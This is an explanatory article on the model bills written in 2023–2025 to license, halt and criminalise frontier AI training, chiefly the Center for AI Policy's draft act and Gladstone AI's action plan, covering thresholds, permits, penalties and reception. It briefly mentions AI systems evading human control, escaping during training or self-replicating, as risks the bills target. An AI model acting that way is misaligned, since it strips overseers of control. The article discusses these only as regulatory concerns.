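# Model bills to license, halt and criminalise frontier AI training, and how opponents used them

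## What is a model bill, and why was licensing proposed for AI in 2023?

A model bill is a complete draft statute that a private group writes in the hope that legislators will adopt it, whole or in part. It has no legal standing. In the United States, trade associations, think tanks and campaigners of every persuasion write model bills, and between 2023 and 2025 several groups that feared catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) wrote their own. Their drafts included provisions to make developers get a government licence before the largest training runs, let officials halt AI work in an emergency, and jail people who defied the rules. No legislature enacted any of them, but opponents of AI regulation cited them in fights over much milder bills as proof of what AI safety advocates really want.

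Licensing AI was not a strange idea when the drafters took it up in 2023. That year, the head of the best-known AI company recommended it to the Senate, and two senators from opposite parties put it first in their plan for a law. How much the drafts prove depends partly on this context.

### From model bill to law

Anyone can write a model bill. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, announced one in April 2024. Its press release, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, lists permits, emergency powers and criminal liability among the bill's contents.

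Members of Congress who want to try out an idea often publish a framework first, which is a short statement of principles with no statutory language. A discussion draft goes further. It has the full legal text, and its sponsors publish it under their own names without filing it, so that critics can get at it while changes are still cheap. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is one. Three Republicans and three Democrats in the House released its 269 pages in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). ("Preemption" means that a federal rule overrides state laws on the same matter.)

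Strictly speaking, a text becomes a bill only when a member of the legislature files it. Staff and the chamber's legislative lawyers normally do the drafting, but a member can file a private group's text word for word. Political scientists have studied this practice in state legislatures. The filed bill gets a number, a named sponsor and a committee. In November 2023, for example, Senator John Thune, a Republican, filed the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* in the U.S. Senate as S. 3312. It had five cosponsors, including the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

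A federal bill becomes law when both chambers of Congress pass the same text and the president signs it, or when Congress overrides a veto. In the states, the governor takes the president's role. Most bills never get that far. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Senator Maria Cantwell said a Thune–Klobuchar bill was one of seven that the committee had approved the year before and that then "got stuck in the lame duck", the weeks between an election and the new Congress (transcript in Lima-Strong, *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, 2025). A model bill is several steps behind those bills and has no legislative sponsor.

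### Frontier models and the compute threshold

Nearly everyone who proposes to license AI means only "frontier" models, those at or near the most capable of their time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model more exactly, as a highly capable foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples of such capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control.

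A rule about training has to apply before anybody knows what the finished model can do, so it needs a proxy for danger that a developer can measure in advance. The usual choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed in training the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

The paper's example threshold is 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a fair figure for a top AI chip of 2023, a developer would need about 29,000 chips running continuously for a hundred days to reach it. Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of the compute alone at nearly $100 million or more. A threshold that high covers training runs by a few very rich companies and excludes university laboratories and small start-ups.

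Much of the appeal of a compute threshold is that it is simple, a company can work out before training starts whether it applies, and anyone who can afford the run can probably afford the compliance costs. But as algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a fixed threshold exempts increasingly powerful systems. Someone could also take an openly released model from just below the threshold and train it further until it exceeds the threshold. The paper suggests lowering the threshold over time and placing some minimal conditions on the open release of models that used ten or a hundred times less compute. It offers 10^26 operations as one option but makes no definite recommendation. The number caught on anyway, and Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a filed bill that applies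 to models above that same threshold.

### Permission, suspension and punishment

The AI drafts borrow their tools from the regulation of older industries. The most familiar tool is permission in advance. An American company, for example, may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the trials and approved it. Lawmakers call such permission a licence or a permit, and in the AI drafts the two words mean the same thing. The law usually requires permission before sale, but sometimes requires it earlier. Anderljung and colleagues point to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before a test flight, and to certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, whose holders must register with the government, pass security checks and submit to inspection. These are closer parallels than drug approval for a law on training an AI model, as distinct from releasing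 one.

Emergency suspension applies to something already approved. In March 2019, after two crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX with immediate effect. The airliner had passed ordinary certification years earlier, and it stayed grounded for twenty months while Boeing and the regulator reviewed the design again. An AI law with this power would let an official stop a training run or switch off a released model before holding a hearing. Whether the power is tolerable depends on details such as who may use it, on what evidence, and how soon a court can review it.

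The penalty for ignoring either order can be civil, such as a fine or exclusion from the market, or criminal, which can mean prison and requires a prosecutor to prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt. Many regulated industries have both. Anderljung and colleagues mostly discuss fines, public naming of offenders and the loss of a licence, but they allow for more severe penalties in "particularly egregious" cases, and a footnote gives the parallel of insider trading and securities fraud, for which people go to prison. Their example of an egregious case is a company that repeatedly releases models that greatly help cybercriminals, does billions of dollars of damage, and ignores explicit instructions from its regulator. The paper, whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, came nowhere near setting out a full criminal provision, but it had already raised the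 possibility of prison, if only in a footnote.

### Who wanted licensing in 2023

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing AI models above a threshold of capabilities (The Washington Times, 2023). When a senator asked the witnesses what rules they would make themselves, Altman's first proposal was an agency that could grant and revoke licences for work above a certain scale of capability. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported that the agency might be American or global. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry who testified beside him, wanted a safety review before wide deployment, like the one for drugs, and a monitoring agency that could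 recall products.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Democratic senators Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican senator Lindsey Graham supported the idea of a federal AI agency. The following month, the executive director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told a House committee that a new body might be needed "to license AI software".

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July, sets out the reasoning for licensing. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly in a new model, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once the public has access, and models spread quickly through theft or open release. Because penalties after the fact may therefore come too late, the paper concludes that governments might require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, "and potentially to develop it as well". A deployment licence would depend on meeting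 safety standards. A development licence might require security against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. The argument for licensing development is that models can be stolen before release, and that companies use them internally or test them on a small scale well before selling them.

The paper argues that licensing is warranted only for the highest-risk activities and could be an excessive burden on the systems of 2023. It warns that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold a licence, that industry might capture the regulator, and that politicians might abuse the power to block a model. According to a note on the first page, the 24 contributors did not all endorse every claim, but they came from three leading AI developers as well as from universities and think tanks. The paper could also cite support from outside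 this group. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, had said "we need a licensing regime". A poll in January 2022 had found 52 percent support for a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, and a later April survey found 70 percent.

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an AI law. Its first item was a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. Companies would have to register if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models ("e.g., GPT-4") or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, they would need programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The oversight body could audit applicants.

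The senators' framework went much further than the academics' proposal. It would have required a licence for GPT-4, which had been on the market since March, while Anderljung and colleagues had reserved licensing for more dangerous future models. It also covered facial recognition, which is not a frontier model. But the framework left open most of what a statute must settle. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reports that Blumenthal hoped for a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still lists the framework as proposed and never enacted in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*.

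Prominent people in industry, research and both parties openly proposed licensing in 2023, so in that sense it was mainstream. But Gibson Dunn's *Oversight of AI*, a law firm's summary of the May hearing and a companion one, found a general consensus that AI should be regulated and no consensus on what kind of regulation or how much. Interest continued into 2024. In April, the month of the Center for AI Policy's draft, four more senators (two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent) set out a plan for federal oversight of frontier AI hardware, development and deployment. Office of Senator Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* limits the plan to the very largest and most advanced models.

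### Altman in 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee under Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had opened the hearing by attacking European-style regulation. Cruz asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union into a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, according to the U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 119-143*, "I think that would be disastrous." Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, agreed and also warned against preapproval requirements in the states.

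The press treated this as a reversal. Fortune (2025) called the testimony "worlds away" from that of 2023, and Tech Brew (2025) headlined its report *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate*. They were right about the direction of the change, but Altman did not strictly disown his own plan. Cruz's leading question described a heavy-handed European process, whereas Altman had proposed licences only for models above a threshold. Lima-Strong somewhat overstates the answer by reporting that Altman called it disastrous to make developers vet their systems before release; Cruz had asked about government approval. Altman also denied that self-regulation was enough. "I think some policy is good," he told Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, adding that as he learned more about how the world works he had grown more afraid of policy going too far. He could easily have brought up his narrower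 2023 licence proposal then, but did not.

Schatz said in 2025 that he did not think anyone, even on the Democratic side of the committee, was proposing European-style preapproval. Yet a Democrat had endorsed a licensing regime two years earlier, and in September 2025 Blumenthal and Hawley filed the bill with the 10^26 threshold, which would fine a developer $1,000,000 for each day that it ran a covered system without government clearance, as Nextgov reported. Altman's tone has since softened towards government review, at least of the voluntary kind. In September 2026 he called the Trump administration's voluntary review of Astra, a forthcoming OpenAI model, a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

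## What would the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft have done?

The framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published in September 2023 left most details of a licensing law open. Seven months later, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) published a draft that settled many of them, including the length of an application form and of a prison sentence. Under its Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (RAAIA), a new federal agency would have sorted AI systems by how dangerous they were. Developers would have had to test moderately dangerous systems every month and get permits for more dangerous ones.

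### The group and its draft

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) called itself a nonpartisan research organisation, though it mostly did advocacy. Besides drafting legislation, by its own account, it endorsed other people's bills, commented on policy proposals, held events and introduced policymakers to AI experts, until it ran out of money and stopped most of this work. It had no part in running the similarly named Center for AI Safety, which sponsored a California bill in 2024.

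In the Center for AI Policy's press release on the draft, executive director Jason Green-Lowe argued that private AI companies lack the right incentives to deal with the risk. He said Congress must therefore pass a law to monitor frontier systems, and the government must be ready to "intervene rapidly in an AI-related emergency".

The Center for AI Policy had already posted the text on 11 March 2024, four weeks before the official launch. In that posting, *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), it said the draft matched one part of a 284-page action plan by the consultancy Gladstone AI, and added that it did not necessarily agree with everything in the plan. It did not mention Gladstone on the April launch page, *Model Legislation* (2024), where it said it hoped congressional offices would use "part or all" of the draft and offered to help them adapt pieces of it.

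Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section in a blog post, *RTFB*. He sympathised with its aims but disliked or could not make sense of many of its provisions. His reading is weakest on the rule-making sections, which he at first left to Google's chatbot, Gemini. Those sections contain some of the bill's most unusual language on Congress and the courts.

### The agency

The President would appoint the head of the new Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, subject to Senate confirmation. Nobody in a senior post could own AI-related stocks or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years. After leaving, senior officials could not lobby for three years and could accept only "reasonable compensation". Mowshowitz worried about officials moving back and forth between the agency and the companies, but he thought these rules might be too harsh. They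 would have excluded many of the people who know most about frontier models. To compete for staff, the agency could hire faster than usual and offer 150 percent of base pay for many posts.

Only one other person, Jules Robins, answered Mowshowitz's public request for people to read the bill. Robins liked that a second official, apparently the Deputy Administrator for Public Interest, would have legal standing to challenge an agency head who was not cautious enough. This would have created pressure inside the agency to refuse permits. Robins worried most that the whole scheme relied on top officials who believed in its purpose.

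According to *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, a hostile article in Reason by Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, the agency would fund itself from the fines and fees it collected. Chilson also writes that prosecutors could charge an agency employee who "willfully and intentionally" refused to perform a duty under the act, so the criminal provisions applied to regulators as well as companies.

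The bill would have required the agency to report to Congress every year and would have protected whistleblowers. Mowshowitz also showed the text to an acquaintance with experience getting political work done outside AI, who called it "a very good v1" but thought creating a new agency was a serious mistake. The acquaintance argued that an existing agency could start sooner and would find logistics and enforcement easier.

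### Four levels of concern

Every AI system would fall into one of four tiers. A low-concern system has no capability likely to pose a major security risk, and its developer has no duties. A medium-concern system has a small chance of acquiring such a capability. For example, it might substantially speed up the development of bioweapons, cyberattacks or fully autonomous agents if it turned out somewhat more powerful or harder to control than expected. A high-concern system either already has a dangerous capability or is at or very near the frontier of AI development, where the threats are not yet fully understood.

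The draft did not define the highest tier, "extremely high-concern". It gave the agency twelve months to do so and thirty months to write the rules for deployment.

The draft would initially have set the boundary between low and medium concern at 10^24 operations in the final training run, a hundredth of the 10^26 that Anderljung and colleagues had offered as an example. On their assumptions about chips and prices, about 290 top AI chips could do that much computing in a hundred days for around $1 million, which is well within a start-up's means. Mowshowitz thought the threshold too low. However, developers who crossed it would have needed only to register and test their systems. Permits would have been required only for high-concern systems, a category defined by what a system can do rather than by how much computing went into it.

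Before training a medium-concern system, the developer would register a plan that listed the people responsible, the place of training (including any cloud service), the maximum compute and the system's purpose. The plan would also give the system's final scores on benchmarks chosen by the agency. Mowshowitz noticed that this was a strange requirement for a model that did not exist yet, and the drafters presumably meant a forecast.

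Once training began, the developer would have to test the model every month. If the model scored 80 percent on any of the listed benchmarks, it would count as high-concern, and the developer would have to report the result and stop training. It is hard to judge how strict this rule would have been without knowing the benchmarks. Few developers would have had to stop if the tests were very hard, but easy tests would have made the 10^24 line in effect a licensing threshold.

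By 1 September each year, the Administrator would review the thresholds for high concern and fix any that were inadequate. Mowshowitz wanted the agency to also drop any threshold that had become unnecessary. A commenter on *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a repost of his review of the bill, said the rule-making section had the same bias, making rules easy to tighten and hard to loosen.

### Four permits

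A high-concern system needed separate permits for the hardware, the training, the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and the deployment. Each permit was narrow:

- The hardware permit covered one particular collection of machines, and a company that wanted to change it substantially had to apply again.
- The training permit covered one system with the features listed in the application. Adding others meant a new permit.
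- The weights permit allowed the holder to possess one set of weights.
- The deployment permit covered the final version of a model and a specific set of users. A substantial change to either meant another application.

A grandfather clause spared systems that already existed.

A company that updates its products every few weeks would have had to file many forms. The bill also left it unclear what counted as a new "feature". When Mowshowitz asked Gemini, its answer was that a new button for clearing the chat history might need a new training permit, while an improvement in the model's efficiency might not, even though the latter matters more for safety. Gemini's answer has no legal authority, but a company's lawyers would have faced the same question with little guidance from the text.

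For narrow systems there was a fast track, with a form of less than two pages. The examples in the bill were self-driving cars, navigation systems, recommendation engines, fraud detection, weather forecasting, tools for finding mineral deposits, economic forecasting, search engines and image generators. (Later Green-Lowe, in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, went further and wrote that the bill explicitly exempted benign systems such as weather models.)

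Mowshowitz thought the fast track should be open to systems with harmless capabilities, whatever their intended use, and he doubted that image generators belonged on the list. Robins saw a bigger loophole. A developer who only wanted to predict supply and demand for commercial purposes could end up training something very general, because the best way to make those predictions might be to forecast the future of the whole planet.

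Applicants would have paid a fee, but the bill gave no amounts. Research, open-source and fast-track applications would have been exempt, and small businesses would have received some support.

### How the agency would decide

The agency would score each application against published criteria, which it would update at least once a year. The draft listed what the criteria should cover but left the standards and the passing score to the agency.

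For hardware, the agency would look at how well the applicant checked its customers' identities, secured its systems against hackers and guarded the machines against theft. For weights, it would use similar criteria and also consider how dangerous the weights were.

The training criteria were more demanding. An applicant would have had to specify the maximum capabilities it intended the system to have, explain why that was safe, and offer a theory predicting how the capabilities would develop during training. It also needed a plan in case the predictions failed, and the plan had to include a full halt and a report to the government. Finally, the applicant had to set a compute budget and a schedule, protect against the model escaping during training, detect attempted unauthorised access, and say who in the company and the government would learn what, and when.

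To deploy a system, a developer would have had to show that it was "robustly aligned", meaning that it would reliably behave as intended under plausible conditions. The agency would then have considered whether the developer could trace the system's use, monitor it and shut it down if necessary, keep it out of countries without adequate AI safety laws, and prevent later modifications from making it more dangerous. It would also have considered whether the system could advance AI research, survive or spread on its own, or help with bioweapons or hacking.

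Applicants could also earn points for insurance, for plans to detect and report incidents, for a "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities", and for their resources, abilities and reputation. The agency could require outside audits, penetration tests (in which hired experts try to break into a system), limits on computing, watermarks or insurance, and it had to explain why if it left out any listed precaution.

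Mowshowitz called the criteria a great start but disliked the scoring. A company might gather expensive chips and staff, collect as many points as it could, and still not know whether it would pass. The points for reputation worried him most, because they meant a company could follow the rules and still be refused a permit. An agency could use them to turn away Elon Musk, or newcomers in general. He would have preferred more hard requirements. But he conceded that a determined company can find a way round almost any technical rule, so a law that, unlike the draft, left no room for judgement would have to be much stricter for everybody.

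A panel of three people called "AI Judges" would decide each application. The Administrator would appoint the judges, and the agency would draw each panel at random. Private technical evaluators would help. The panel would have 60 days to approve the application, refuse it, attach conditions or request revisions, although the drafters allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the capacity to meet this deadline.

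A company that lost could appeal to a permanent board, which could reconsider the whole matter, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought this was backwards. Criminal courts give defendants several chances because convicting an innocent person is the worst mistake they can make. For an AI regulator, the worst mistake would be to approve a dangerous model, yet the bill gave the extra chances to the companies. His argument has some merit, but it fits poorly with his complaint about reputation points, because the more discretion a panel has, the more a refused company needs a way to appeal.

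### Systems that could hardly get a permit

RAAIA did not ban open-weight models, which anybody can run and modify because the developer publishes the weights. It directed the agency to consider both the risks of open release, above all that nobody can recall a published model, and the benefits of collaborative and transparent development. It also ruled out "automatic determinations".

Mowshowitz checked an open-weight model against the deployment criteria. Its developer cannot trace who uses it, keep it out of particular countries, prevent modifications or shut it down, and any user can retrain it to remove the safeguards, so it fails five of the eight criteria he counted. He concluded that a high-concern model with open weights could not pass these criteria or any other reasonable ones, and that the promise of fair consideration was therefore almost meaningless. His argument is convincing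 for high-concern models, but it does not apply to medium-concern models, which needed no deployment permit whether or not their weights were open.

For extremely high-concern systems, the draft required the agency to consider whether the architecture was fundamentally safe and whether the developer had mathematical proofs of alignment. The agency also had to consider whether the system was inherently unable to help make weapons of mass destruction, replicate on its own, or accelerate science and engineering enough to endanger national security. Mowshowitz expected the answer to be no every time for any system that deserved the label, except perhaps if a future method of proof emerged. So this tier was in effect a ban on deployment until safety techniques improved, though where the ban would begin was still undecided.

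### Chips and lawsuits

Large training runs need large numbers of specialised chips, so a government that knows where the chips are knows who could attempt one. RAAIA would have set up a registry of high-performance AI hardware. According to Reason, anyone who wanted to "buy, sell, gift, receive, trade, or transport" even a single covered chip would have had to file a form, and failing to do so would have been a crime. Mowshowitz wanted the bill to be more specific about which chips counted. Robins objected that a registry might not catch developers who trained on scattered machines without amassing specialised chips, which a recent Google paper suggested might be possible for a frontier model. Mowshowitz took the problem seriously but expected scattered training to be very inefficient for some time.

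The civil liability section was very severe. Developers would owe the public a duty of care and face strict liability, which means paying for harm even without proof of carelessness. Where several companies shared responsibility, a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them. Both private citizens and the government could sue, and courts could add punitive damages. The draft made an exception for honest errors, but developers could not defend themselves by arguing that their model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen the misalignment. Mowshowitz, who favoured civil liability in principle, suspected that this went too far.

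### Crimes and sentences

RAAIA divided its main offences into felonies, with sentences of 10 to 25 years, and misdemeanours, with sentences of six months to a year plus fines. Many of the offences come in pairs, as Mowshowitz's list shows:

| | Felony (10 to 25 years) | Misdemeanour (6 to 12 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Training a system after the agency has refused a permit | Using or improving a frontier model without a permit |
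| Conditions and requirements | Knowingly violating the conditions of a permit | Reckless conduct that leads to a failure to meet requirements |
| Applications | Knowingly making false statements, or fraudulently promising safety precautions | Knowingly submitting an incomplete or misleading application |
| Orders and tests | Ignoring an emergency order and failing to take steps within one's power to comply | Intentionally lowering a benchmark score to escape regulation |

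The felonies mostly require knowledge or open defiance. Mowshowitz did not expect anyone to fear prison unless they deserved it, though he agreed that ten years would often be too much for an engineer who ignored a permit condition. Robins thought the penalties too light for certain violations that might turn out to be pivotal, and a commenter on *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* found several penalties too weak.

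Oddly, someone who trained a high-concern model without ever applying for a permit would have faced at most a year in prison, while someone who applied, was refused and trained it anyway would have faced at least ten. The law often punishes defiance of a direct order more harshly than a failure to file paperwork, and someone who never applied might not have realised that the model needed a permit. But the misdemeanour also covered people who did know, and Mowshowitz saw no reason to treat them leniently. He also thought that faking a benchmark score should be a felony, since it is a lie to the regulator like any other.

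### Emergencies

The draft would have let the President declare an emergency over an AI-related risk to national security, without waiting for an accident or an attack. The emergency could have lasted up to a year, and any extension would have needed Congress's approval.

According to Mowshowitz, during the emergency the government could suspend permits, stop work on frontier AI, require safety precautions, limit access to hardware, seize model weights or impose a general moratorium. It could also "take any other actions consistent with this statutory scheme" that the Administrator thought necessary against an imminent major security risk. Reason adds that the Administrator could seize and destroy hardware and software, and quotes a passage about guards "physically removing any unauthorized persons from specified facilities".

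The Administrator, an appointed official, could also have used these powers to shut down frontier AI work before the President acted. Green-Lowe wrote that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval, while Reason gave the period as six months.

Mowshowitz disliked emergency powers in general but could not think of an alternative. He asked whether a President who believed that an AI system was about to cause a catastrophe should wait for Congress to pass a law. He suspected that any President would act regardless, and he preferred that the law set out the power in advance. Robins thought that overreach was a real risk and that better safeguards probably existed, but doubted that any law could deal with so many unknowns without granting powers broad enough for someone to abuse.

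Section 6 of the draft protects the emergency powers "granted by Section 11", but in Mowshowitz's walk-through, Section 11 deals with appeals and the emergency powers are in Section 16. Presumably the drafters had renumbered the bill and missed a cross-reference.

### A worked example

Suppose a company plans a training run of 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the 10^24 threshold. On the same assumptions as before, the run needs about 1,450 chips for a hundred days and costs roughly $5 million, or $50,000 a day. Assuming the model is not near the frontier, it starts out as medium-concern, so the company registers its plan and begins training.

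In the first monthly test, no score comes near 80 percent. On day 60, after 3 × 10^24 operations and $3 million, the model scores 82 percent on one benchmark. The company must report the score and stop training. The model is now high-concern, so the company needs a permit to continue training, as well as permits for the chips and for the weights it already holds.

The company applies for a training permit, and the panel takes its full 60 days to decide. If the company keeps paying for the idle chips, the wait costs another $3 million, as much as the training has cost so far. (A company that rents by the hour or has other work for the chips would lose less.) The panel then refuses the permit, perhaps because the company could not explain why its model had improved faster than planned.

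The company can give up. It then loses the $3 million it spent on training and whatever it spent on waiting, but nobody has committed a crime. It may be able to salvage something from the day-30 version of the model, which had passed its test and so still counted as medium-concern.

The company can appeal to the board and then perhaps to a court, but it cannot resume training in the meantime. Besides legal fees, the delay costs up to $50,000 a day while the chips stand idle. If the company revises its plan and applies again, it pays another fee and waits up to 60 more days. The new panel may approve the plan on condition that the company buys insurance and pays for an outside audit. Both are then legal obligations, and a manager who knowingly skips the audit commits a felony.

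If the company ignores the refusal and switches the chips back on to finish the last 40 days of a $5 million run, the people who knowingly do so risk 10 to 25 years in prison. If the finished model hurts someone, the company also faces strict liability and possibly punitive damages.

The company could have committed a lesser crime earlier, on day 60, by continuing to train without applying or by making the model do badly on the test so that it scored 78 percent. Each is a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of a year. A company that expected a refusal would therefore have had a reason not to apply, at least until the agency found out. The Administrator could then issue an emergency order to stop if the model posed a serious enough risk, and anyone who ignored the order would face the same 10 to 25 years as a company that kept training after a refusal.

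## How did the other drafts of 2024 and 2025 differ from it?

On 11 March 2024, the day the Center for AI Policy first posted RAAIA, a four-person consultancy called Gladstone AI released an action plan that went further. It proposed a licensing agency with almost the same name as RAAIA's and, in a worked example, a legal ceiling on training compute at about the level of GPT-4. The Center for AI Policy's revised bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025 (RAIA), was less strict than its first and exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training.

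### A report for the State Department

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded Gladstone with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, officials at many of their early briefings agreed that the risks were serious but thought another department should deal with them. In late 2021 they found a State Department bureau that already handled nuclear, chemical and biological threats. The bureau wanted a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors, and Gladstone won the $250,000 contract.

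The plan was a consultant's advice to the State Department, not an advocacy group's bill, and the contract gave it no official standing. The plan's first page states that the views are the authors' and not the government's, and the department did not answer TIME's questions about it. Only Congress, not the department, could create a licensing agency.

Beall had left Gladstone by the time the plan came out, and on the day of its release he launched a political action committee that aimed to get an AI safety law passed by the end of 2024. In June, Gladstone AI (2024) published a guide urging Congress to explore licences for model developers, hardware providers and data centres. The company also wanted developers to demonstrate a model's safety before building it. It described itself as a for-profit business that earned most of its revenue from government and avoided donors and venture capital.

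*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) grouped its recommendations into five "lines of effort". In the first one to three years, the executive branch would monitor AI development, impose interim safeguards on developers and tighten control of the supply chain. It would also train officials, prepare for accidents and pay for safety research. For the permanent regime, Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration that could make rules and grant licences, and would pass a law on civil and criminal liability. The last line of effort was a set of international agreements, with an agency to verify them.

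The permanent regime is the fourth line of effort, and the Center for AI Policy presented RAAIA as matching it. The two are closely alike, since both have a new agency, four tiers of AI system, licences, criminal liability and emergency powers. The Center for AI Policy wrote that it was "proud to be working alongside Gladstone AI", so the overlap was hardly a coincidence, though it is not clear who borrowed from whom. The two texts differ mainly in how much computing they would have allowed.

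### The ceiling on training

Harris and colleagues measured safety by what they called an AI breakout timeline, the time someone would need to train a system from scratch that matches the best existing one. A longer timeline gives a government more warning. Their example regime aimed for a timeline of 18 months for a GPT-4-level system, under worst-case assumptions.

A rough calculation turns such a target into a limit. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. At the chip speed used earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^22 operations in 18 months. Someone with 1,100 chips could match GPT-4's training in that time, so a government that wants 18 months' warning has to know about every larger cluster. If better algorithms halve the operations needed, the number of chips falls to about 550.

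The plan's example had four tiers:

- Below 10^23 operations, a model was in the lowest tier.
- From 10^23, the developer had to check the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A score of 70 percent moved it up a tier.
- From 10^24, the developer needed government approval and had to protect the weights from theft.
- From 10^25, nobody could train the model at all, because the authors thought the risk of losing control of it was too high.

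At 2023 prices, these thresholds correspond to about $100,000, $1 million and $10 million of computing. RAAIA required only registration and testing above 10^24 operations and set no ceiling measured in operations. Other advocates chose thresholds in the same range. ControlAI, a campaign group, for example, proposed a training licence from 10^25 operations.

TIME reported that the agency could, for example, set the ceiling just above the computing used to train GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's figure, but if the outside estimate is right, the model had already used twice the amount in the top tier. Either way, the leading companies could not have trained anything much larger than the models they were already selling.

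When an online reviewer objected that the thresholds were too low, Gladstone replied that they were all illustrations, meant to show how an agency could work out a consistent set. It added that any fixed recommendation might have been out of date within months. The executive summary supports this reply, since Harris and colleagues wrote in it that they expected regulators "to set their own thresholds". Jeremie Harris also told VentureBeat that they had deliberately left some details open until it was time to implement the plan.

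So it is wrong to report 10^25 as Gladstone's proposed limit, but the reply covers only the numbers. TIME lists the ceiling itself among the recommendations and reports that the agency could raise it as evidence of safety accumulated or lower it if existing models proved dangerous. Jeremie Harris said in an interview for GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that the question was not how to stop AI development, and he told VentureBeat that a full stop was unrealistic. The plan would have left most AI work alone, but a ceiling near GPT-4 would have meant a halt of unknown length for the few companies at the frontier.

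Gladstone wanted the interim safeguards to resemble the permanent regime. It looked for existing laws, such as the Defense Production Act, that might let the executive branch impose the safeguards without waiting for Congress, but acknowledged that those laws might not apply.

### Weights, crimes and emergencies

Gladstone was also harsher than the Center for AI Policy on open weights. RAAIA directed its agency to consider the benefits of open release as well as the risks. According to TIME, Gladstone wanted the authorities to "urgently" consider a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with jail for offenders. Edouard Harris called open source "overall massively positive for the world" and said the authors had spent a lot of time looking for ways to avoid the recommendation. They made it because anyone with the weights can cheaply remove a model's safeguards.

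TIME also describes a proposal that the agency could explore blocking the publication of research that makes algorithms more efficient, so that compute limits stay effective. The proposal concedes that this might harm the American industry and be unfeasible. RAAIA regulated hardware, models and their developers, and Mowshowitz's walk-through of it mentions no such control on research.

The executive summary's brief passage on criminal law would have Congress define who along the supply chain is culpable for accidents and for the use of AI as a weapon. The full plan reserved criminal penalties for the most brazen or damaging violations, such as defying an order to stop. For civil claims, it proposed a duty of care and strict liability. Unusually, a developer in a lower tier could gain protection from strict liability by volunteering for the stricter supervision of the licensed tier.

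Like RAAIA's, the emergency powers ranged from suspending a single licence to imposing a general moratorium. Gladstone would also have let a company sue for its economic losses if the government's action later proved unjustified. This would not restart a halted training run, but it would give officials a reason to hesitate before halting one on thin evidence.

### How people received the plan

Greg Allen, who directed an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the ceiling without some outside shock, since American policy at the time used compute thresholds to trigger reporting and other requirements, not to make training illegal. He had some sympathy with the worry about open weights but asked whether a ban would drive open-source developers to Europe.

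David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, saw both "a lot of hype" and "a lot of real-world threats" in the report. The headline of TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) summed up his view as hype with a good plan.

Some coverage was several steps removed from the text. Fox Business' *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans* summarised TIME's article and described a new agency "putting a leash on" computing power. Hot Air's *Govt. Report Warns Dangers of AI at Potential 'Extinction' Levels* (2024), a conservative commentary, uses the same phrase but puts it in quotation marks as Gladstone's own suggestion. Neither TIME's article nor the executive summary contains the phrase. Hot Air's objections do not depend on the misquotation. The commentary doubted that a new federal agency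 would solve anything and expected China and Russia to ignore any international limits, so that the United States would restrain only itself.

### A smaller request in July 2024

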